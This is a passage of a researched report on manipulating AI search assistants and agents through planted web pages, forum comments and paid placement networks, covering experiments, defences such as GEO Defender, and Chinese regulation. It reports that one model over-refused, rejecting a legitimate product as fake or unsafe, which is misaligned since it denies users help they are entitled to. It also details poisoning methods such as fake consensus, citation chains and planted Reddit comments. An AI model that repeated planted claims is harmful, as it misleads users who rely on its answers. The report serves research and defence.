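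Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but it also rejected legitimate products. When the researchers repeated the ten OpenClaw questions with only real search results, Claude gave no useful answers. In eight cases, it wrongly treated OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini, which was easier to fool, gave a sound answer to all ten questions.

Claude's mistake depended partly on the stakes. The researchers changed four tasks so that the agent only had to read information, for instance to report flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still withheld a useful answer in three of the four cases. It rejected none of the other legitimate tools in 11 tests, which suggests that its distrust was specific to OpenClaw. The samples are small, but they show why a low attack success rate isn't enough to call an agent reliable, since an agent can achieve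 one by distrusting honest newcomers, as in the theory of cheap pseudonyms.

### Comments on pages that agents already read

A manipulator can add text to a page that agents already find, instead of trying to get a new page into the search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and canceling an internet contract.

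The agents worded their searches in many ways but kept finding the same forum threads and videos. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages they retrieved came from eight platforms for user-generated content, mostly Reddit. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the page of this kind that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever the agent retrieved that page again, their software inserted about 13 words promoting an invented business or product into the extract the agent received. If the agent didn't retrieve the page, what it received was unaltered. The experiment therefore measures how often false content reaches the agent, whereas SearchGEO gives the agent such content directly.

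Co-STORM received the altered page in 60.6 percent of its runs. When it did, its report mentioned the invented name 50.6 percent of the time. No report mentioned the name without this exposure, so the overall rate is the product of the two:

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or 30.7 percent

| Agent | Received the altered page | Cited it, if received | Mentioned the name, if received | Mentioned the name, all runs |
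|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but its introduction describes the same range as the share that mention the invented name after the agent has received the altered page. The results above agree with the introduction. The abstract also gives a citation rate of 30 to 53 percent for an attack on an entire Reddit community, but this range is also the rate of mentions after exposure, and it comes from a test with up to three full threads per topic.

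In the full-thread test, the planted passage was longer but made up at most 4 percent of the text the agent retrieved. Surrounding a false claim with honest comments therefore gave only limited protection.

A report that warned against the product would also count as mentioning it, so a mention is weaker than an endorsement. In one published example, however, Co-STORM called an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin "highly recommended" and cited the altered Reddit thread.

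Getting the altered text in front of the agent was a major obstacle, which manipulators could reduce by altering more pages. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised Co-STORM's overall rate from 30.7 to 40.9 percent. Results also varied by topic. After seeing the altered text, the three agents mentioned the invented antivirus product in 20 to 60 percent of reports, while STORM never mentioned the invented cryptocurrency investment. These figures are rough because there were so few questions per topic.

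After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already planting content there to influence AI answers. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on posts in such communities, this time with planted text promoting a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 cases and mentioned the compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10 percent). The questions were more varied than in the main test, so a single page came up less often.

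All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so newer models might respond differently. The researchers also gave their original 176 questions to two commercial products but could observe only which pages the reports cited. The eight platforms accounted for 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations and 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157, or 12 percent. Gemini therefore appears more exposed, although a system can read a page without citing it.

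### What a simulated search leaves out

SearchGEO assumes that the fakes have already reached the top results, so to get a manipulator's chance of success on the live web, we would have to multiply the paper's success rates by the chance of exposure, as in the calculation for Co-STORM.

Suppose the antivirus vendor uses fake consensus against Gemini 3 Flash, which endorsed the product in 72.7 percent of cases. If the three pages appeared together in only 2 percent of relevant searches, close to the rate at which classic spam pages got through retrieval, the overall endorsement rate would be about 1.5 percent. If they appeared together in 60 percent of searches, the rate would be about 44 percent. We can't determine from the experiment which figure is closer to the truth.

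The simulation also leaves out competition for search rankings. On the live web, the vendor's pages would compete with established magazines and other manipulators' pages, they would have to get past the search engine's spam filters, and their positions would change from week to week. About 30 percent of the honest results in SearchGEO contained only a short extract, so the fake pages may have faced weaker competition than they would have online.

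Zhang and colleagues come closer to real conditions because their agents searched the live web and could miss the altered page. But their software added the text after the search, so they had to assume that a real comment would survive moderation and be indexed by the search engine. If moderators removed half of the comments before an agent could read them, the overall rate would fall by about half. They also chose pages from records of the agents' own searches. A real manipulator could get similar records by running the same open-source agents, but would have to guess more about a commercial product's searches.

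None of these experiments shows whether users would act on the recommendations, or whether the resulting sales would pay for the work. They are more useful for comparing models. Every model in SearchGEO received the same first set of results for each question, so differences in what the models saw can't explain most of the gap between 0 and 31 percent.

### Warning the model

The simplest defence is a standing instruction to be suspicious of web content. SearchGEO tested this on three of the more vulnerable models, which were told to prefer reliable kinds of source, to look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and to treat all web content as potentially hostile. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent on MiniMax-M2.7.

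Citation chains remained the most successful attack on all three models. On Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded slightly more often with the warning than without it, but the warning reduced the success rate of fake consensus from 73 to 55 percent. Requiring several independent sources offers limited protection when a manipulator can supply several that look independent.

The software around a model can also change how it responds. The researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, using its default settings except for a few changes to make the comparison fair. The success rate of a fake authority rose from 27 to 59 percent on Gemini 3 Flash but fell on the other two models. The researchers didn't identify the cause, so a developer would need to test each combination of model and software.

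### Removing or detecting planted text

Blocking platforms where anyone can post would stop the attack that Zhang and colleagues studied, but would also remove useful evidence. A company's website gives the official way to cancel a contract, while former customers can describe the obstacles they met. When the researchers blocked the eight platforms, Co-STORM didn't search for replacements and used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5.

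An automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that the score mainly reflects the model's writing ability and doesn't capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but it means the score doesn't support their claim of a serious loss of quality. The loss probably depends on the topic, since forum posts are more valuable to someone canceling a contract than to someone checking a drug dose. Blocking would also miss smaller forums and hacked sites.

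Another approach is to look for unnatural text by measuring its perplexity, or how improbable it is according to a language model. Some older attacks on AI systems used garbled strings with very high perplexity. The planted comments in Zhang and colleagues' study had lower perplexity than genuine forum posts because a language model had written them fluently. A filter against high-perplexity text would therefore tend to remove real customers' comments and keep the planted ones.

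Checking the finished report didn't help either. The researchers compared each manipulated report with the same agent's unmanipulated version. These were more alike than two unmanipulated reports on different questions about the same topic, because the planted text had changed only a small part of the report.

Nestaas and colleagues discuss a different proposal, in which separate copies of a model each read part of the evidence and a program combines their answers. This could work for a question with one correct answer, such as who holds an office, but they doubt it would suit a choice among competing products. A manipulator with several pages could also still influence several of the copies.

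### Training a defence against GEO

Li and colleagues tested a more elaborate defence, GEO Defender, which acts at two points. First, a smaller program called a reranker orders ten candidate pages and passes the top five to the language model. GEO Defender trains the reranker to place rewritten pages lower. The language model then answers using written notes about warning signs and honest pages that merely look suspicious. Another model develops these notes by comparing answers that were manipulated with answers that weren't.

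The reranker's training uses a correction for each page:

correction = log(new ranking probability ÷ original ranking probability)

For example, if training lowers a rewritten page's probability from 0.20 to 0.05, its correction is −1.39. If training raises an honest page's probability from 0.10 to 0.12, its correction is +0.18. Training favors higher corrections for honest pages than for rewritten ones. It also penalizes large differences between the corrections for two honest pages, so honest pages mostly keep their original order.

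The researchers trained the defence on 36 examples and tested it on 616 others. The test examples used seven methods of rewriting pages, four of which did not appear in the training examples. The figures below are averages for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM-5.2. The last column compares the use of honest pages with their use when all ten candidates were honest.

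| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Warning to the model | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The warning reduced manipulation most on GPT-5.5, but partly by making the model use less evidence of any kind. GEO Defender reduced the use of rewritten pages far more than the warning did, while preserving the use of honest ones. On GPT-5.5, the reranker and the notes each reduced the rate from 45 percent to about 10 percent, and together they reduced it to 5 percent.

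The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer used a rewritten page as a source, and the rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals. Many of the original pages might have appeared in the answers anyway, since five of the ten candidates always reached the model. The 50 percent success rate without a defence therefore doesn't mean that the models endorsed falsehoods half the time, and it isn't comparable with the rates in SearchGEO, where the products were invented. The test also doesn't show how well GEO Defender would handle three fake sources that agree.

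The newer models still responded to this kind of optimization. Without a defence, GPT-5.5 used the rewritten page in 45 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53 percent. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates describe the systems of mid-2026.

GEO Defender's success creates a problem for honest site owners. If they add true statistics and clearer headings to an accurate page, it may end up with the same features as a manipulated page and lose most of its visibility in AI answers. GEO Defender's high score for preserving honest pages doesn't rule this out, because the researchers counted every rewritten page as an attack.

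The seven rewriting methods also weren't designed to defeat GEO Defender, but manipulators would have time to adapt to it. Smirnov's rewriter learned from another model's choices without a description of that model's preferences. A manipulator who could query a defended search engine often enough might train a rewriter the same way.

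## Manipulation found in deployed AI assistants

The experiments with fake pages do not show whether anyone publishes such material on a large scale or whether it reaches the assistants people use. The most detailed evidence comes from China, where companies openly sell places in AI answers. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such operation's publishing accounts and then checked how often AI answers cited its articles.

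### What GEO vendors sell

Every March 15, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, airs a prime-time program about companies that cheat consumers. For the 2026 program, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how he used generative engine optimization (GEO) software, bought on an ordinary shopping site, to write and distribute reviews by imaginary customers and experts. A popular chatbot soon recommended the wristband, and three days later several did. *AI Poisoning* associates this trade with hidden instructions, but the insider used false articles, which are false evidence rather than prompt injection. Because CCTV staged the demonstration, it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

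A three-month subscription to such a service costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone. A seller who makes $40 on each sale would need 13 extra sales to pay for the cheapest subscription. One vendor told CCTV that he had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get them into the top three on any AI platform. In the Chinese text of the broadcast on the news site Huanqiu, he also says that he has to keep "feeding" the platforms new articles because AI companies update their algorithms every week, which may be true but also helps him sell subscriptions.

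Public companies buy these services too. The AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes meetings before earnings announcements at which companies, their publicity firms and GEO vendors plan what chatbots will tell investors. The vendors charge roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a quarter and guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask an AI system about the results will see the client's version. This account comes from a GEO company executive, who benefits if the service sounds dependable.

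The founder of another vendor told CCTV that "every business loves it", and that companies do it themselves while hoping their competitors won't. Nestaas and colleagues predicted much the same dilemma from experiments with fictional cameras.

### From two articles to 466,357

Tang and colleagues first hired a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a company that didn't exist. These were the only articles they knew for certain were placements (promotional pieces published for a paying client). The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and 360kuai, a content platform run by the search company Qihoo 360.

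The researchers then used a weakness that every placement shares: it has to name the client. They collected the other articles by the two accounts, had a language model pick out the names of likely clients, and discarded names that ordinary writers often mention. They searched the platforms for the remaining names and examined every account whose titles contained one. An account joined the "network" if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs:

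- It promoted at least two clients.
- Its titles for a client were the same as, or very similar to, another account's.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that did so.

The researchers searched the new accounts for more client names and repeated the process. They also extended it to Baijiahao, the self-publishing platform of the search company Baidu. They stopped on each platform when fewer than 15 percent of the accounts in recent searches were new members of the network.

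The researchers found 11,680 accounts in this way and accepted 3,755. They collected articles from 2,016 of these, then set aside 31 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content, which left 1,985. These accounts had published about 733,000 articles. The researchers classified 466,357 of them as placements and the rest as padding, mostly reposted news and company announcements.

That total is uncertain because only 11 percent of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers inferred the others from the title's format, the text or the account's history, and a human checker agreed with their labels on 89 percent of a sample of 153 articles. They also estimate that their searches found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that this method could reach, so the network may be larger than they measured.

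The rule for accepting accounts is also hard to assess. A human checker examined 72 accounts and judged that 65 belonged to the network. The rule accepted 60 of those 65, but also 5 of the 7 that didn't belong. Its precision was 92 percent, compared with 90 percent for accepting all 72 accounts. The rule also doesn't show that one company controls all these accounts. Several agencies could be renting them, or an independent writer could have taken money from two brands.

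### Ordinary products and accounts without readers

Most earlier studies of search spam found gambling, counterfeit goods or other illicit trade, partly because researchers were looking for it, and mostly missed ordinary businesses. In this network, 96 percent of the placements for lesser-known clients promote ordinary goods and services. Consumer goods make up 36 percent, health products 17 percent and financial services 14 percent. Such businesses can still be harmful, since the clients include sellers of liver pills, lenders and a stock-tipping service.

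The median Bilibili account in the network has 9 followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets that the researchers found there. One account, named like a news outlet, has published 915 articles for 44 clients but has only 3 followers. The publishers evidently rely on search engines and AI assistants to find their articles. On Baijiahao, however, the median network account has thousands of followers.

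Most accounts published placements without first building a reputation. Among the main group of Bilibili accounts, 68 percent published a placement as their first article, and 96 percent published one within 90 days. A spammer who wants a trusted website may have to buy an expired domain, but a new Bilibili account immediately gets some of the platform's reputation. This resembles the abuse of trusted hosts that Google has tried to stop, except that Bilibili provides the space for free.

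The network's articles changed as Chinese AI assistants began to search the web. On Bilibili, the share of placements that were "listicles" (articles that rank or recommend products) rose from 16 percent in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025. Most of this change came from new accounts. Among 211 accounts active in both years, the median share rose only from 7 to 10 percent. Of the listicle titles from 2026, 63 percent offer a ranking, and 51 percent include the year, which makes an article look current. These features also help in ordinary search, so the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that publishers were writing for AI assistants.

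### How often assistants cite the network

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions, such as which brand of liver pills is good, to nine AI systems. For nine questions about product and service categories, the systems cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. They counted the pages that came from the network at three levels:

- **Strict:** a network account published the page.
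- **Extended:** the page meets the strict test, its title closely matches that of a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account. This catches copies on other sites.
- **Broad:** the page meets either of those tests or simply names the client.

Suppose an assistant cites the dishonest antivirus vendor's planted article on Baijiahao, a copy of it on a news portal, and a magazine's honest review that mentions the product. The strict count is one page, the extended count two, and the broad count three.

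By these measures, the network accounts for 4.5, 7.2 and 20 percent of the cited pages. The strict figure misses copies and the broad one includes honest coverage, so the true share probably lies between them. The researchers found a few genuine news outlets and mistaken matches among the pages, and removing these lowers the first two figures to 3.9 and 5.8 percent.

The table also includes results from a separate test of how often answers named a client and the leading brand in the same category.

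| AI system | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
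| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin cited about 60 of the roughly 71 pages that meet the strict test, so the 4.5 percent figure is weak evidence about the other systems. Baidu runs both Wenxin and the platform Baijiahao, which supplied 27 percent of Wenxin's citations. Among the accounts that had promoted the clients in the test, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. A vendor's choice of platform seems to strongly affect whether assistants cite its accounts.

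The researchers tested ChatGPT using two 2024 models through an API, and Gemini using 2.5 Flash, so these results don't describe what users of the current apps would have seen. They also based their questions on the titles of the network's articles, which gave those articles a good chance of matching. They couldn't test Doubao, a widely used Chinese assistant, from the United States.

None of the three levels shows that the network changed an answer. An assistant might have named the brand anyway, from its training or from an honest page. Even the strict test shows only who published a page, not whether a client paid for it or whether the model gave it any weight.

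One case comes closer to showing influence. From June 2024 to September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements for a bicycle brand. Many of the placements described "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. One of those answers cited both a network article and a page on another site containing the same 2,630-character passage. The phrase is distinctive enough to suggest that Wenxin took it from this group of pages, although the researchers couldn't tell which was the original. Google's AI Overviews named an established competitor as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

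### Whether buying more placements helped

Tang and colleagues compared 14 clients that had long-running campaigns with the leaders in their categories. They asked eight of the systems one question about each category, three times. Of the 334 usable answers, 52 percent named the client and 68 percent named the leader. With only 14 categories, the true gap could plausibly range from 37 percentage points in the leader's favor to 7 in the client's.

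Brands of similar size that bought no placements would be a better comparison than the leaders for judging the effect of placements. A company that can afford months of promotion may already be fairly well known, so the 52 percent may partly reflect existing recognition. An assistant can also name a brand without endorsing it.

The number of placements didn't predict how often clients were named in answers, either among these 14 clients or among 40 others whom the researchers divided into four groups by number of placements. From the group with the fewest placements to the group with the most, clients were named in 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 cases. A few pages may be enough to get a client named, which would fit the experiments in which three fake sources changed a model's recommendation. Vendors may also publish more for brands that are harder to promote, or the placements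 may have little effect.

Results depended much more on the category. The client appeared in at least 79 percent of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17 percent in four, including cat food. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. A vendor who guarantees a top-three place for any product is probably promising too much.

GEO vendors seem to get their own names into answers. Network accounts had published 2,628 placements advertising GEO services. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers included at least one vendor that the network promotes.

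### How the network changed after the broadcast

CCTV's program showed ranked lists as examples of manipulation. In December 2025, before the program aired, half of the placements by the main group of Bilibili accounts were titled as rankings. By September 2026 that share had fallen to 18 percent, while the share titled as a buyer's question, such as which brand to choose, had risen from 14 to 22 percent. The number of accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall.

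Part of the change came from different accounts doing more of the posting. Of 135 accounts with at least 20 placements both before and after the broadcast, 81 reduced their share of rankings, compared with about 68 expected if shares had drifted at random. Rankings fell from 54 to 40 percent of these accounts' combined placements, a much smaller drop than in the group as a whole. There is no comparison group that the broadcast couldn't have affected, and clients may have wanted different articles for other reasons.

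The bicycle campaign changed later and more suddenly. From March to August, 87 of its 118 placements were rankings. In the first days of September, only 9 of 80 were. Most of the rest were articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then explained the client's "real" standing. The new titles came from accounts that were already posting for the client. The spammers had changed only the wording, which they can do in an afternoon.

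Tang and colleagues note that the September change coincided with a bulletin from China's internet regulator, which they say named malicious GEO marketing. That wording comes from the regulator's April notice. The September bulletin doesn't mention GEO, so it is a less convincing explanation for the sudden change.

### The Chinese regulator's campaign

On April 30, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The notice, available in English as *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious GEO marketing as a form of "AI data poisoning". The notice also covers people who sell tools and tutorials for it, and AI services that don't cross-check or link to their sources.

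Existing law covers much of this business. China requires advertising to be identifiable, and official guidance from 2024 applies the rule to online articles that promote products without an advertising label. An unlabeled placement can therefore be illegal even if everything in it is true. This makes enforcement simpler in principle, since officials don't have to prove that one product is worse than another, but they still have to show that someone paid for the article.

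In the campaign's first phase, officials dealt with more than 26,000 accounts and removed over 1,300 AI-related goods from sale, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). In the second phase, they dealt with more than 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Neither bulletin gives a separate figure for GEO, and the campaign also covered faked disaster footage, impersonation, violent videos and much else, so the totals can't show whether it hurt GEO vendors.

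Tang and colleagues' data can't settle this either, although they seem to show the network operating as before. The team could collect articles only from accounts that still existed in autumn 2026, so articles from any account a platform had already deleted would be missing from every month, including those before the broadcast.

The regulator has aims beyond protecting shoppers. China Media Project argues that the Communist Party now uses "AI poisoning" as a term for an ideological threat, and that real harm to consumers helps justify wider control of information. Another government could copy the rule on unlabeled advertising without the rest of the campaign.

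### Signs of coordination

An assistant that learned in 2025 to distrust ranked lists would have caught less of the network a year later. Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts instead. Many of them promote unrelated clients, share titles and post about the same client at the same time, which makes the business cheaper to run. Shared reviewers expose Amazon sellers in much the same way.

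The researchers tested whether accounts posted about the same client in the same weeks more often than chance would predict. To estimate chance overlap, they shifted each account's posting history by a random amount of time, which preserved the spacing of its posts but removed any coordination in timing with other accounts. For the median client on Bilibili, accounts shared 61.5 percent of their active weeks with another account promoting that client, compared with 29.4 percent after the shift. The difference was statistically significant for 98 of 175 clients, or 84 after correcting for multiple tests. On 360kuai, the difference was not significant for any client after the correction.

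Copying between platforms is even clearer evidence. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles. In these pairs, the second copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the first. One title pattern, a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

Vendors could easily disguise some of these signs, for example by delaying each copy for a random number of days. Keeping separate accounts for every client or writing every article from scratch would take more work. Honest publishers can also look coordinated, because many news sites run the same press release on the same day, and 51 accounts that initially met the rule turned out to be genuine outlets. An AI company might therefore do better to count a group of matching pages as one source than to block them.

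### Reporters, moderators and scam shops

Outside China, most of the evidence comes from demonstrations and complaints. The best-known example is Germain's claim to be a champion hot-dog eater. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that he published one article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, and cited a contest in South Dakota. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that he spent about 20 minutes on it and that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. His page had no competition because nobody else was writing about hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Futurism reports that Lily Ray, a search consultant, told the BBC that chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago. She may well be right, but her firm sells advice on search and may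 benefit from the claim.

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a study with a similar result. Researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week, but most of the researchers' posts on other topics had no such success. The study is more informative than a single stunt because it includes failures.

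Sellers appear to be doing this on Reddit already. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone treatments. They accused companies that sell these products of secretly posting there to influence chatbots. Moderators see patterns that outsiders don't, but they can't see a poster's motive, and they also blamed the forum's problems on a surge of genuine interest in peptides. Their complaint supports the premise of the simulated forum attacks, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The ban also stops honest users from sharing their experiences, and it may have little effect on sellers who can post on other forums.

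Chatbots also send shoppers to fraudulent shops. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a company called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent recommended it and only 9 percent warned against it. Podqi gains publicity from alarming results, and the study doesn't show that the shops' owners were trying to influence chatbots. They may have built the sites for Google and ended up in chatbots' answers by accident.

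### Planted sources or missing ones

Assistants may repeat poor sources because nobody has published anything better, a gap researchers call a data void. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation reflect such gaps rather than manipulation.

Several of these observations fit that explanation. Germain chose a topic that nobody else had covered, and the made-up concept did better than other topics. Podqi found risky shops more often for small brands and for questions about a brand's regional website. If a brand has no German site, the only pages that match a question about one may be fakes. In Tang and colleagues' study, the assistants usually used a reliable record when one existed. Of 25 answers about whether a stock-tipping client was reliable, 19 mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though the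 network had published articles defending the client.

Other cases are harder to explain by gaps in the available information. People have written a great deal about fitness wristbands and road bikes, yet assistants recommended the Apollo-9 and repeated the bicycle maker's invented title. A researcher also got ChatGPT to recommend a fake deodorant brand over real products, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), although that is a single anecdote. If clients succeeded mainly by filling gaps, one might expect them to do better in categories without a dominant brand. Answers named them slightly less often there (47 percent of the time, against 54 percent elsewhere), but the difference could be chance, and good information can exist in a category with no dominant brand.

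The two explanations can both be true, because a vendor can look for a data void or create one by inventing a brand or phrase that nobody else uses. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Publishing reliable pages should help if the main problem is missing information, even if the planted pages stay online. If planted pages can outweigh reliable ones, somebody has to remove or discount the planted pages.

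Researchers could test this by saving the pages an assistant retrieved and rerunning the same model with the planted pages removed, reliable pages added, or both. If the client disappears from the answer only when the planted pages are removed, those pages were influencing the answer despite better evidence. If adding reliable pages is enough, the lack of them was the more important problem. To test the search step too, researchers could invent several harmless products, some in well-covered categories and some in neglected ones, and buy placements for a random half of each group. A data void would explain success in the neglected categories but not in the others.

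When a platform deletes a group of coordinated accounts, researchers can also compare how often assistants name the affected clients before and after the deletion, using clients whose accounts survived as a control. Tang and colleagues plan to release their questions and the assistants' answers, which could provide the baseline. They will withhold the real names of the accounts, so outside researchers would need the platforms' help to identify which clients had lost accounts.

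## How AI agents differ from search engines as targets

Vendors who want to appear in AI answers use methods that spammers developed for search engines, so the remedies that worked in search might work again. Some people who know the business expect a faster repeat of the 2000s, but others think agents have a weakness that search engines never had.

### Whether the precedent holds

Joost de Valk, who created the search optimization tool Yoast, argues in *AI optimization is replaying early SEO, just faster* that the incentives, tactics and outcome will be the same as in early SEO. In his view, people game any ranking system until its measures of quality improve. Early spammers had to write their pages or pay someone to do it, but a program can now produce a thousand in a morning, so a cycle that took years takes weeks. Operators also detect spam faster, although spammers can learn from every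 penalty. De Valk expects the operators to win because in the long run they do better when users get good answers.

McKaye (2026) takes the opposite view in *Retrieval poisoning isn't a spam problem*. He notes that Google's penalties don't fit a comment planted in an honest forum thread, the kind of page an agent should read. A competitor left out of the agent's answer may also never find out. McKaye therefore blames the design of agents that trust whatever they fetch. He cites the forum experiments by Zhang and colleagues and concludes that no defence keeps an agent both safe and useful.

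That conclusion is too strong. If the design alone were at fault, all models should be about equally vulnerable, but SearchGEO found large differences between them. GEO Defender also greatly reduced the use of rewritten pages. Neither test used short comments in real forum threads, so McKaye could still be right about those. He concedes that commercial agents are probably harder to manipulate than the open-source ones in the experiments, and that search engines have dealt with comment spam for two decades.

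Both writers also expect a similar remedy, giving more weight to sources with an established reputation. De Valk welcomes this, but McKaye fears that agents will favor companies with legal departments over customers who have used the product. The theory of cheap pseudonyms supports his worry.

In April 2024, Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier predicted in the *Atlantic* essay *It's the End of the Web as We Know It*, republished on Schneier's blog as *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, that companies would hire consultants to get their brands into AI answers, as many now do. They worried more that honest writers might stop publishing on the open web if models used their work without sending them readers, leaving the optimized pages behind. In November 2026, Search Engine Land reported on a study that found the click rate of Google's top result had fallen 44 percent that year. Writers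 are evidently losing visits from search, though that doesn't show how many have stopped publishing.

### Learning from clicks

A search engine can record what people do with its results. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* reproduces passages from the US government's antitrust case against Google on how Google does this. Google records which result a person clicks, how long they hover over it, and whether and how quickly they come back. It trains a ranking system called Navboost on 13 months of this data, which Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. According to one passage, user data is "a critical input" at every stage of search.

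The judge, Amit Mehta, considered the data valuable enough to make Google share some of it. Competitors would receive records of clicks, hovering, location and device at least twice in five years, although appeals could delay this for a long time (Kahn, 2025, *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason to cheer*). According to FindLaw, Google doesn't have to hand over the models it builds from the data. The court's definition of eligible competitors includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity (Constellation Research, *US v. Google ruling*).

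Clicks help search engines detect spam because disappointed visitors leave quickly. If 1,000 people open the dishonest antivirus vendor's page and most return to the results within seconds, the search engine has 1,000 observations about that page. When an agent reads the page for users, they never visit it. If the agent recommends the vendor's program to 1,000 users and one in 200 complains to it, perhaps weeks later, the operator has five complaints. Each answer may have drawn on eight pages, so the operator has to work out which page was to blame.

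An assistant that gets its results from Google or Bing benefits indirectly from their click data, but there will be less of that data if people continue to click less. This gives manipulators an advantage against agents that they didn't have against search engines. The advantage is smaller for plausible lies, because clicks measure whether a page satisfied its reader, not whether it was true. For example, a shopper who believes an invented laboratory test has no reason to return quickly to the search results.

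### Who controls the index

Google can remove a site from its own index, but many AI companies search an index that belongs to someone else, partly because Google wouldn't share its own. Kahn recounts that OpenAI asked to use Google's index in 2024 and Google refused. Many AI companies turned to Microsoft's Bing, and many also bought results from SerpApi, which runs Google searches and copies the results. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI hoped to answer about 80 percent of its search traffic from its own index but was "nowhere near close".

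OpenAI has since made progress on its own search index. *ChatGPT built its own search index* (Rudzki, 2026) reports that for two months in mid-2026, data sent by ChatGPT's servers included the supplier of each search result. The suppliers were OpenAI's own index, called Labrador, and three outside scraping services. Rudzki works for Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, but *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) also describes an in-house index. The data Southern reports showed no difference in how the index served publishers with and without licensing deals.

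A lawsuit revealed some of the other suppliers. On November 2, 2026, the *New York Times* sued Brave, which runs a browser and a search engine, for allegedly copying its articles and supplying them to AI companies. The suit names Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as Brave's customers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *New York Times sues Brave over alleged content scraping*).

| Assistant | Known or reported sources of search results |
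|---|---|
| Gemini and Google's AI answers | Google's own index |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own index, scraping services, Microsoft and others |
| Perplexity | Its own index; SerpApi (2025); Brave, according to the lawsuit |
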